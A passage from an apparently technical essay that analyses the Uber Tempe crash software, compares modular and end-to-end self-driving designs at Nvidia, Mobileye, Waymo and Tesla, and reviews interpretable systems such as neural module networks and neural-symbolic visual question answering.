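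The discarded positions would have been enough to predict Herzberg's path. Going by the lane widths in the report, the left through lane began about 20 feet from the median. She was about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left lane at 3.9 seconds. She had therefore covered about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or 5.9 feet per second, a brisk walk. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in 2.3 seconds and reach the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact. The system found her partly in its path at 1.5 seconds, though the positions are rough and the close match is partly luck. Extending a straight line through the two positions would have given the warning while the car was still 74 metres away, whether the moving object was a pedestrian, a bicycle or something else.

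### Could the car have stopped?

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a low limit means that the brakes come on gradually. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert her to do so.

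Uber had introduced this "action suppression" because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. After the one-second delay, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the crash. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

At 44 mph the car was travelling at 19.67 metres per second. If full braking of 7 m/s² begins at once, the stopping distance is

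v² / 2a = 19.67² / 14 ≈ 27.6 m.

With the jerk limit, the brakes need 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. In that time the car covers

19.67 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 ≈ 25.3 m

and slows by only 4.9 metres per second. Stopping from the remaining 14.77 metres per second takes another 14.77² / 14 ≈ 15.6 m, for a total of about 41 m. A car at 44 mph covers that distance in about 2.1 seconds, although the stop itself takes about 3.5. The calculation assumes a level road and brakes that respond instantly, and it ignores any easing of the brakes just before the car comes to rest. (The NTSB report also contains a figure of 2.1 seconds, but it is the time needed to stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g, the hardest braking that the Tempe police thought the car capable of there.)

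The car had begun to slow slightly for a planned right turn, so it was 41 metres from the point of impact a little over 2.1 seconds before the collision. Until then, a correct prediction would have let the software stop the car within its limits, and the situation would not have met the software's definition of an emergency. After that, the same prediction would have triggered the suppression, and the car would have travelled almost another 20 metres before the software re-evaluated the situation. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact, when the class was "bicycle" and the car was 48 metres away, would have left about 7 metres to spare. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, with 22 metres left.

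Removing the suppression alone would have let the car start braking 1.2 seconds before impact, but with the jerk limit still in force, this would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. With the higher limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

However, the car could have missed Herzberg without stopping completely, by slowing enough for her to get out of the way. The Volvo had factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off while driving the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors, and the braking system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to pass, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated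 the scene on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

Volvo's system resembles the bottom layer of Brooks's robots, which avoided collisions whatever the layers above were doing. Uber disabled Volvo's system because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems with Volvo's help after the crash.

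### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone was distracting her, not the software. She streamed a television show throughout the trip and looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last glance down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and she took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

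The company had made such inattention more likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and supervisors rarely watched the footage of the operators. It had no safety division or formal safety plan. People are poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB's list of contributing causes included inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

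These findings affect how much of the crash can be blamed on the software's architecture. Everyone involved expected a developmental system to misclassify things, which is why the car had an operator. The operator was supposed to respond to misclassifications, but she would get no alert until the software had spent a second checking, and the software flaw determined how much depended on her.

### Two readings

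One explanation is that the interface between perception and planning was too narrow. The sensors had recorded Herzberg's positions, but the component that predicted her path kept losing access to them. The data-processing inequality describes this kind of loss, and no improvement to the planner alone could have made up for it. The loss was also worse than the usual multiplication of error rates suggests, because each time the system changed her classification, even to a more accurate one, it discarded good information about her movement.

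An early blog post on the NTSB's preliminary findings, *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, located the main failure in the perception system. The classifier did fail, since it never classified the pedestrian correctly. But the error was so harmful because the software's use of her past positions depended on how it classified her. Whether that is a fault of perception or of reasoning depends on how one separates the two, and the NTSB counts path prediction as part of perception.

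The same evidence also supports a more favourable view of separating perception from planning. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, investigators built their timeline from a summary of the logged data and a playback of the sensor information, both supplied by Uber. For each moment, the logs recorded Herzberg's assigned class and predicted path, which an outsider could compare with what she was doing. Investigators could see that the radar and lidar had detected her and that her predicted path reset whenever her class changed, and they could trace the resets to a particular rule. They could also have replayed the scene with a single network trained from sensors to steering, but it would not have contained such a rule.

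Uber then changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the class changed, and to allow a pedestrian to be assigned the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. The company also removed the one-second suppression, raised the jerk limit and allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version, the software classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that impact.

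The simulation is limited evidence for the repair, because Uber ran it itself, on one scene, and the new version contained other changes, some of them planned before the crash. The new software also recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian early on, so the simulation barely tested the new rule, which was meant for objects whose class keeps changing. The straight-line calculation above is better evidence that keeping the history would have helped, though it too covers only this one case.

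The second reading better explains what to change. The first is an objection to restricting the flow of information, while the second is an argument for a readable interface. Uber's repair let more information through and kept the interface readable. There had been no need to withhold an object's past positions from the path predictor, so the restriction had no safety benefit to offset its harm. An end-to-end network would not have contained this rule, but it might have learned to neglect people crossing away from crosswalks if they were rare in its training data.

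Here too, a readable interface was not enough to get a flaw fixed. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash with an equally readable interface, but the rule that discarded tracking history was still in use on the night Herzberg died.

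## Waymo, Tesla and end-to-end driving

After the Tempe crash, Uber kept perception, prediction and planning as separate stages but passed more information between them. Other engineers had argued for decades that separating the stages was a mistake. They trained a single network on camera images and a human driver's actions, so that no programmer had to decide which facts about the road the planner would need. Waymo and Tesla, two of the leading American developers, now both use end-to-end training, but they disagree about how much structure to keep inside the system and how many kinds of sensor it needs.

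### The first networks that steered

In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network), which steered a vehicle on public roads. The network's single hidden layer had 29 units. A later project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, trained a small radio-controlled car called DAVE on hours of human driving and sent it through an alley full of junk. The car crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings.

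The chip maker Nvidia then tried the idea on a full-sized car. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable numbers that turns the image from one front camera into a steering command. Nvidia's engineers called the system DAVE-2, but it became known as PilotNet, the name used in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020). The output was 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn. On a straight road r is infinite but 1/r is zero, so the output changes smoothly between left and right turns.

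For training data, the engineers recorded about 72 hours of driving and kept only the stretches where the driver was staying in a lane. Good drivers rarely leave the lane, so the data had few examples of getting back into it. The engineers therefore mounted two more cameras, to the left and right of the middle one. An image from the left camera looks like the view from a car that has drifted left, so they paired it with the steering that would bring such a car back within two seconds.

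On a typical drive in New Jersey, PilotNet steered the car about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Nvidia's simulations counted each human intervention as six seconds, and by that measure 98% means one intervention every five minutes. The car also covered ten miles of a divided highway without an intervention. PilotNet controlled only the steering, so it never had to decide whether to brake for someone.

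Bojarski and colleagues expected end-to-end systems to perform better in the long run because their internal parts adjust to the final task. Engineers choose goals such as finding lane markings partly because people understand these goals, but a network that meets one perfectly may still steer badly. Nvidia had designed the early layers to extract features and the late ones to act as a controller, but after joint training the engineers could no longer tell where feature extraction ended and control began.

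### How much data would be enough?

Also in April 2016, two researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, argued for the opposite approach in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016). They compared one network trained from sensors to controls with a system of parts that each have a clear meaning, such as a vehicle detector. They focused on the extremely low failure rates that a car needs.

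If a system fails in a fraction ε of situations, a tester who only watches for failures needs to observe about 1/ε situations to expect one. If ε is one in a billion, that means about a billion situations, and training may take far more.

Now suppose that engineers build the part that prevents collisions with other vehicles out of a detector and a rule for responding to dangerous vehicles. Let z₁ be the event that the detector misses a vehicle, and z₂ the event that a vehicle is in a dangerous position. Then

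P(failure) = P(z₂) × P(z₁ | z₂).

The detector is assumed to be no more likely to miss a dangerous vehicle than any other, so P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ P(z₁). This seems reasonable, since dangerous vehicles are close and therefore easy to see. Odd vehicles are also more likely to be at the roadside than directly in front of the car. Engineers can then test the detector on vehicles of every kind and multiply its error rate by the rate of dangerous positions, without waiting for an error and a dangerous position to occur together.

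The general version concerns a failure that happens only if T events all occur. If earlier events raise the probability of each event by at most a factor c, then

P(failure) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T).

With T = 3, c = 1.1 and each probability at one in a million, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Observing a single failure at this rate would take about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ examples. By the paper's formula, about 16 million examples with none of the three events are enough to establish the bound with 95% confidence. The gap between these two sample sizes grows exponentially with T.

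This depends on the failures being nearly independent. If a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in a million and fail independently, both miss the same vehicle one time in a trillion. But if half of the camera's misses happen in conditions that also blind the radar, both miss one vehicle in two million, and c is 500,000 instead of 1.1. Engineers can't establish that c is small by testing the parts separately, because c depends on how often one part fails when the other has failed.

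The formula also assumes that the system fails only when all its components fail at once. In the pharmacy, each added stage made the system less reliable because one misread dose could be enough to cause a failure, whereas two detectors that back each other up make a system more reliable. This benefit comes from redundancy, so two end-to-end networks using different sensors would also have it if their failures were nearly independent.

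Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the whole system almost never fails while all its parts work. Their example of such a failure is an exploding tyre. Uber's rule for discarding an object's history is a more ordinary example, since such a rule can cause a crash even if every part works as its designers specified.

Later theory gives mixed results on how much labelling intermediate steps helps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies a model that reaches an answer by applying the same learned step T times. If the training examples show every step, the number of examples needed does not grow with T. If they show only the final answer, it can grow in proportion to T, which is still far slower than exponential growth. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs the opposite case, in which the step contains many unknown details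 but every possible version of it gives the same answer after two applications. Learning the step therefore takes many examples, even though learning the answer takes none. Neither paper is about driving, but the second result is similar to the example of the postcode on the prescription.

### The brake light on the dashboard

More data from the same drivers cannot cure every problem with imitation. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. When the driver brakes, an indicator on the dashboard lights up. The network learns to brake whenever the indicator is on. (Some retellings move the light to the car in front, where it would be a sensible reason to brake.)

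Suppose the camera takes ten images per second, the driver brakes for five seconds in every hundred, and the brake indicator light lags one image behind the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first image of each braking and on the first image after it. That makes two errors in 1,000 images, or 99.8% accuracy. But a car driven by this rule would never brake, because the light only comes on once the car is braking.

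The network treats an effect of the driver's action as the cause of that action. This error can't be detected from the recordings, because the effect and the cause always occur together in them. They occur separately only when the network's own actions start to determine its input.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the player's previous action to the input. In Pong, the network with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better and played worse. They also point to an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the near-photorealistic world of a video game. Two identical networks learned from overhead images, and one of them also received the car's past path:

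| | With the car's past path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the network given less information did better on all three measures of actual driving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because the easiest behavior to learn is repeating the expert's previous action.

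As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues first train a single network to work with any subset of its inputs. They then either let different versions of the network act and compare the results, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the versions disagree. Both methods require information that the recordings do not contain.

This complicates the lesson of the data-processing inequality. Hiding the dashboard gives the planner no new information, and the best possible planner would not need it hidden. But training doesn't always find the best planner, so a restricted interface can improve driving by removing a shortcut. The designer still has to know what to remove. Uber's software lost a pedestrian's past movement, which it needed, while the networks in Wang's experiment drove better without information about the car's own past movement.

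### UniAD and a test that needs no cameras

By 2023 researchers were combining separate stages with joint training. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented UniAD, which keeps the familiar stages but chooses and trains them to improve the final plan. UniAD first merges the images from several cameras into a grid of features that represents the scene from above. One stage then finds and tracks other road users, and another finds lanes, dividers and crossings. A third predicts several possible paths for each road user, and a fourth predicts which parts of the grid will be occupied. The planner uses all of this to choose the car's path.

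The stages exchange queries, which are learned vectors that each represent something such as a vehicle or a piece of road. A query can carry hints and uncertainty that a label or a box would leave out, whereas Uber's path predictor had to rely on a class label. Each stage also learns to produce outputs that people can read, such as boxes, lanes and paths. Another query represents the self-driving car and passes through the prediction stage with the others, so the model can predict how the car and its neighbours will react to each other.

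Engineers train UniAD in two phases, according to *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, a set of slides from Shanghai AI Laboratory. They train perception first because the whole system then learns faster. In the second phase, they train all the stages together but freeze the part that builds the grid, so the planner's errors never change how the system processes the camera images. The slides also report that tracking and mapping improved the prediction of movement, and that predicting movement and predicting occupied space helped each other. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, calls UniAD a conceptual turning point for the field.

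UniAD's planning scores were harder to interpret. They came from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The test compares the path a model plans for the next three seconds with the path the human driver took, and checks whether the planned path would have hit anything. The test is "open-loop", meaning the model's decisions never affect what happens next.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, built a small network without any cameras. It received only the car's own speed, acceleration and direction of turn, plus a command such as "turn left". They compared it with versions of UniAD that had more or less access to the car's own motion, and with a rule that keeps going straight at the current speed. The figures are averages over the three seconds:

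| Model | Distance from the human's path | Collisions | Paths that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without the car's motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, motion used to build the grid | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| UniAD, motion also given to the planner | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Small network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

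The network with no view of the road did as well as UniAD or better on the two usual measures, distance and collisions. Li and colleagues also fed blank images to VAD, a similar system that received data on the car's motion. Its perception failed completely, but its planned paths were on average only 9 centimetres farther from the human driver's. When they instead halved the speed reported to the planner, the error rose from 37 centimetres to more than 3 metres.

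This was possible because the car was driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the data, where continuing as before is usually right. It is the same problem as the dashboard light, but across a whole research field. Perception still mattered, since the network without cameras ran off the road almost twice as often as the best UniAD (last column of the table). Li and colleagues also added map perception to their own simple camera model. Its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. Turns made up only 13% of the test, so the average hid the benefit.

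A result from UniAD is relevant to the safety checks in today's cars because it shows that a final check can do harm if it considers only one danger. Before UniAD outputs a path, it can adjust the path to avoid the space it expects other road users to occupy. This step reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the share of paths that hit the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%, because the adjustment ignored the road edge.

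*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that nobody had shown UniAD working in a closed loop, where the model's actions change what it sees next. Evidence from later systems is inconsistent. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports a model that needs no hand-made 3D labels and collides in 0.43% of cases at three seconds, against 0.71% for UniAD. It also beat VAD by a wide margin in a closed-loop simulator. *MAP* (2025) found that switching off the outputs of the perception modules hardly hurt an existing planner. But the slimmer model it proposed did comparatively badly on collisions, and the paper suggests that too much had been removed, including tracking and motion prediction. In *UniTeD* (2026), training perception and planning jointly worked better than keeping them separate. Extending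 the same generative method from planning to perception added 0.7 points to a driving score that was already above 84. These systems differ in many ways at once, but they suggest that the value of an intermediate task depends on whether the planner uses it well.

### Waymo's EMMA

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has tested using a single model for both perception and planning. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) further trained Gemini, Google's model for text and images, on driving data. EMMA receives camera images, a route instruction and the car's recent positions, and outputs text that includes the coordinates of its planned path. The same model can also list the surrounding objects or describe the lanes when prompted. A model trained on planning, object detection and lanes together did better at all three than models trained on each alone.

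EMMA can also write an explanation that describes the scene, the important objects, what those objects are doing and the general decision, such as "keep speed". Training on such explanations improved its plans, but writing the explanation before the path rather than after it made no significant difference. This suggests that the explanations probably help by shaping what the model learns, and that the model doesn't rely on the written reasons when it chooses a path. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the readable outputs are not guaranteed to agree with the plan, although they usually do.

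EMMA was a research prototype. It could use at most four frames of video, needed a lot of computing power and had no access to lidar or radar.

### What runs in Waymo's cars

In December 2025 the company described its commercial system in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. The system has two parts that take in the scene and a third that turns their results into driving:

- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It reacts fast and produces both a list of objects and embeddings.
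- The driving VLM, a vision-language model trained using Gemini, is slower and handles unusual situations. If a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the VLM can suggest another route.
- The world decoder uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do, produce maps and generate possible paths for the car.

The encoder and the VLM pass embeddings to the decoder, and during training the decoder's errors flow back through the whole system. The system also produces structured descriptions, including objects, their attributes and road elements. Waymo uses these to check the car's decisions, to run large simulations efficiently, and to give clear feedback to a separate model that grades the driving. The full-sized models are too big for a car, so engineers train smaller ones to imitate them.

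Waymo's decoder therefore receives a readable object list and also embeddings that contain much more information. This avoids the loss of information that contributed to the Tempe crash, because the planner's input isn't limited to a fixed list of classes. But after an accident, an investigator could find that the object list was correct and still not know what in the embeddings led to the decision.

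A separate layer in Waymo's cars checks each path that the system proposes. In August 2026, Waymo added in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* that this layer uses AI, compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo also argues there that the many small specialised models of its early days, which it calls "modular spaghetti", became unmaintainable as the system grew, and that a pure end-to-end system is a black box in which nobody can fully trace a decision.

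The value of the check depends on the factor c in Mobileye's formula. Waymo calls the layer independent, but according to the December post, the world decoder also generates signals for validating the paths. If the layer relies on the encoder's list of objects and the encoder misses a pedestrian, the planner and the check can fail together. Neither post gives enough detail to estimate how often this might happen.

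General Motors has arrived at much the same design. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026) describes shared encoders, readable tracks and maps, a path generator that uses both these outputs and the embeddings, and limits that act directly on the path. He argues that placing limits around a pure end-to-end network improves safety but leaves the network hard to inspect. He is making the company's case for its own product and gives no measurements.

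### Tesla's case for one network

Tesla's cars rely on cameras. The company used to work on a modular system too, which was easier to debug, but replaced it with an end-to-end network. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, explained why in October 2025. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him saying "codifying human values was really difficult".

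Elluswamy's example was a large puddle. A car can drive through it or briefly enter the oncoming lane, which is normally dangerous but may be fine if the driver can see that nobody is coming. People make such trade-offs easily, but programmers struggle to write rules for them, so he wants the network to learn them from human driving.

He also argued that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined, whereas end-to-end training adjusts the whole network at once. He said that a single network also takes a predictable time to respond, and that engineers can improve its handling of rare situations by adding data. Finally, he appealed to Sutton's bitter lesson.

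The puddle is a good argument for learning how to decide, but a learned planner could weigh the same options from a readable description if it included the puddle, its size and how far ahead the road was visible. Elluswamy's point about the interface is stronger because nobody can list every such detail in advance. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, agrees. He told Understanding AI that no list of variables is enough to make a good driver.

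However, a system can drop the fixed list and still have modules. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, and that they can train a system with several parts this way. Waymo's design is an example. The argument about response time also depends on the network. A model that writes out its reasoning word by word can be slow and unpredictable, which is one reason Waymo runs a faster encoder beside it.

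### How far the designs have converged

Understanding AI concludes that Waymo's and Tesla's systems are more alike than their fans believe. Both rely on large models trained end to end. If Waymo removed its sensor fusion encoder, the rest would look much like the systems of Tesla and of Wayve, a British company that also favours a single network. Yet Wayve's diagram of its "pure" design includes a safety subsystem, and Understanding AI suggests that Wayve and Tesla play down the modular parts of their systems because investors like a simple story. This is informed guesswork, since Tesla publishes little about its software.

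Waymo and Tesla still disagree about what to add to the learned core. Waymo adds lidar, radar, detailed maps, structured descriptions and a separate check of each path. Tesla bets that cameras and a better-trained network will be enough.

Each company describes its rival in a way that helps its own case. Elluswamy contrasts Tesla's approach with "modular" competitors, although Waymo now trains its system end to end. Dolgov calls a single model like EMMA "wildly inadequate" for driving safely at scale without a human. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard. Axios remarks that the standards Waymo wants others to accept also favour Waymo itself, because of its long head start.

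### Crashes, recalls and investigations

Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that Waymo's cars drove more than 170 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to December 2025, and compares their crashes with those of an average human driver covering the same distance in the same cities. The largest reduction is 92%, which fits the company's claim of a more than tenfold drop in crashes with serious injuries. For crashes that injure anyone and crashes that set off an airbag, the reductions are 82% and 83%, though not necessarily in that order. The comparisons are Waymo's own, but the differences are too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

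They are weaker evidence about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause about two deaths in 170 million miles. Even a record of no deaths over that distance could easily be luck. The rarer a failure is, the more driving it takes to measure its rate, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's 1/ε implies.

Tesla also publishes figures on the miles between crashes with its software switched on. In its customers' cars, however, a driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the figures measure the software and the driver together. If one version of the software would cause a crash every 100,000 miles on its own, and drivers prevented 95% of these crashes, Tesla would record one crash per 2 million miles. A version twice as dangerous would produce the same figure if drivers prevented 97.5%.

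The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had repeatedly examined both companies' systems by the end of 2025. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. As in Tempe, the cars detected the object but mispredicted where it would go. Waymo found that the error occurred because the pickup and the tow truck were facing different directions, and it recalled the software in early 2024. It issued another recall in May 2025 after minor collisions with gates and chains.

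In October 2025 the regulator began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses, and in December the company recalled the software of about 3,000 cars that might drive past them. It is illegal to pass a stopped school bus while children are getting off. A layer that checks paths against traffic law could have caught this, so either it didn't cover the rule properly or it lacked the information to apply it.

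Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 because its older driver-assistance system, Autopilot, did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In October 2024 the regulator opened an investigation into the newer system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that the system had run red lights or driven in the wrong direction. (Opening an investigation is not a finding of fault.)

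It would be easy to read the crashes in poor visibility as evidence against end-to-end networks. But they may have more to do with relying on cameras, since a modular system without radar or lidar would have to cope with the same glare. The companies' safety records differ in several other respects too:

| | Waymo's driverless cars | Tesla's customer cars |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
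| Detailed maps made in advance | Yes, as an additional input | No |
| Person responsible for taking over | None in the car | The driver |
| Where they drive | Areas that Waymo has chosen and tested | Wherever their owners take them |

Any of these differences could change the crash rate more than the choice of interface does. Some also bias the comparison in opposite directions. Tesla's drivers lower its crash rate by preventing crashes that would otherwise be attributed to the software, while Waymo lowers its own by avoiding places where its cars are not ready to drive.

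To measure what the structured parts contribute, engineers would have to compare versions with and without them in a closed loop, keeping the sensors, maps, training data and roads the same. Waymo has the simulator to do this, and Thirumalai's remark suggests that the company has tried something similar, but neither of its posts reports figures from such an experiment.

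## Readable interfaces: symbolic question answering and concept bottlenecks

Waymo's planner receives unreadable embeddings as well as a readable object list. Researchers have built other systems in which the readable part is supposed to contain all the information the decision depends on. Some of these systems answer questions about a picture from a table of the objects in it. Others identify the features that an expert would look for in an X-ray or a photograph, and reach a conclusion from those features alone.

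### Networks assembled to fit the question

Visual question answering systems, which answer questions about images, can score well by guessing. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) cites models that answered "snow" to "what covers the ground" regardless of the image, because that was the most common answer.

One way to discourage guessing is to make the system take the steps that the question calls for. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, built a new network for each question out of reusable parts. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", a standard grammar parser works out how the words depend on each other, and the result determines which modules to connect:

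1. Two "attend" modules scan the image. One produces a heatmap that is bright wherever something is red, and the other a heatmap that is bright wherever there is a circle.
2. A "re-attend" module shifts the circle heatmap upwards, so that it is bright above the circles.
3. A "combine" module keeps the regions that are bright in both heatmaps.
4. A "measure" module answers yes if anything bright is left.

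The training data contain only images, questions and answers, with no labels for what "red" looks like. Training uses the module for "red" in every question about red things and adjusts it whenever the answer is wrong. On synthetic pictures of shapes, the method outperformed its competitors by up to 25 percentage points. On photographs it did about as well or better, with an advantage on questions that required several steps.

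People can inspect the heatmaps, but the answer doesn't come from them alone. Andreas and colleagues combined the modules' prediction with that of another network, which was given only the question. It supplied details that the parser had dropped, such as whether the answer should be "kite" or "kites". It could also guess that a bear is brown, which is reasonable when the photograph is blurred, but then the answer doesn't come from the heatmaps at all. The modules can't use any part of the question that the parser drops, and the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) traced the method's limitations to the parser.

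### A table of objects and a program

In 2017, Justin Johnson and colleagues published CLEVR, a test designed to limit guessing. Its images are computer renderings of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, two materials and different sizes. Its questions come from 90 templates, and each question has a program that computes the right answer.

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, separated perception from reasoning completely for this test. One network finds the objects in the image and writes their properties into a table. Another translates the question into a program. Ordinary Python code, with nothing learned in it, then runs the program on the table. Suppose the first network produces this table, with positions measured from left to right:

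| Object | Shape | Size | Colour | Material | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cube | Large | Red | Metal | −2.1 |
| 2 | Sphere | Small | Blue | Rubber | −0.4 |
| 3 | Cylinder | Small | Red | Rubber | 1.3 |
| 4 | Sphere | Large | Grey | Metal | 2.0 |

The question is "How many metal things are to the right of the blue sphere?" The program runs as follows:

1. Start with all the objects: 1, 2, 3, 4.
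2. Keep the blue ones: 2.
3. Keep the spheres: 2.
4. Find everything to the right of that object: 3, 4.
5. Keep the metal ones: 4.
6. Count them: 1.

If the vision network had misclassified the grey sphere as rubber, the answer would have been 0, and anyone could have found the error by comparing the table with the image. The code has no access to the image, so only the table and the program can influence the answer. This system has all four kinds of separation: separate weights, separate training, a readable interface and restricted information flow.

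To train the vision network, Yi and colleagues rendered 4,000 scenes with every object labelled. They gave the question network a few correct programs to start from. After that it learned by trial and reward, and the only reward was for a right answer. The results depended heavily on the number of programs it started with:

| System | Annotated programs | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | 90 | 74.4% |
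| Yi and colleagues | 180 | 89.5% |
| Yi and colleagues | 270 | 99.8% |
| Johnson and colleagues (learned execution of programs) | 700,000 | 96.9% |
| MAC (end-to-end) | None | 98.9% |
| People | None | 92.6% |

The 270 programs amount to three per template. Separating perception from reasoning added less than one percentage point of accuracy over MAC, a network trained end to end, even with the help of object labels that MAC didn't need. But the table takes up less than 100 bytes per image, compared with at least 20,000 for systems that store the image or a network's features. The programs were also usually the right ones. Johnson's system, when trained on 9,000 programs, reproduced only about half of the true programs, and it often reached the right answer through a long program that was wrong. Such a program is easy to read, but it misleads anyone who takes it as the explanation for the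 answer.

A second test showed that labels in a readable table can be misleading. In the training images, cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. The test images swapped the two sets of colours. The accuracy of Yi's system fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, below four less strictly separated systems, which scored between 68.7% and 78.8%. Its vision network had learned to identify shapes partly by their colour, so the label "cube" in the table partly reflected an object's colour. Because the parts were separate, the researchers could find the fault and correct it without changing the rest of the system. They trained a new shape recogniser on greyscale images, and accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 98.4%.

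The system did worse on questions written by people, answering only about 67% of them correctly on the same kind of image, even though its vision network had nothing new to recognise. Its programs could express only what the question templates had required.

### When the layout matters

A good reason to build a system from modules is that it might handle combinations it has never seen. Someone who knows what a violin is, what a car is and what "under" means can check whether there is a violin under the car, however unusual the question. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this with images of five scattered letters and digits and questions such as "Is there an A left of a B?" With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each character named first in a training question was always paired with the same second character. The models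 therefore trained on only 144 questions, each with thousands of images, and were tested on the other 4,896.

All the modular networks in the comparison had three modules, one for each of the two characters and one for the relation, but they connected them differently. In a tree, both character modules process the image, and the relation module combines their results. In a chain, one character module processes the image and passes its result to the other, which passes its own result to the relation module.

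The tree answered almost every new question correctly, while the chain did barely better than chance. The chain could learn the task when the training data included every question, so it could represent the answers, but what it learned from fewer questions didn't carry over to new ones. When every module in the chain had access to the image, the chain did about as well as ordinary networks such as MAC, which had an average error rate of 13.7%, and FiLM, which had 34.7%. The chain and the tree are equally modular, so modularity alone doesn't explain the tree's success. A likely explanation is that the tree lets the relation module compare two positions regardless of which characters are there.

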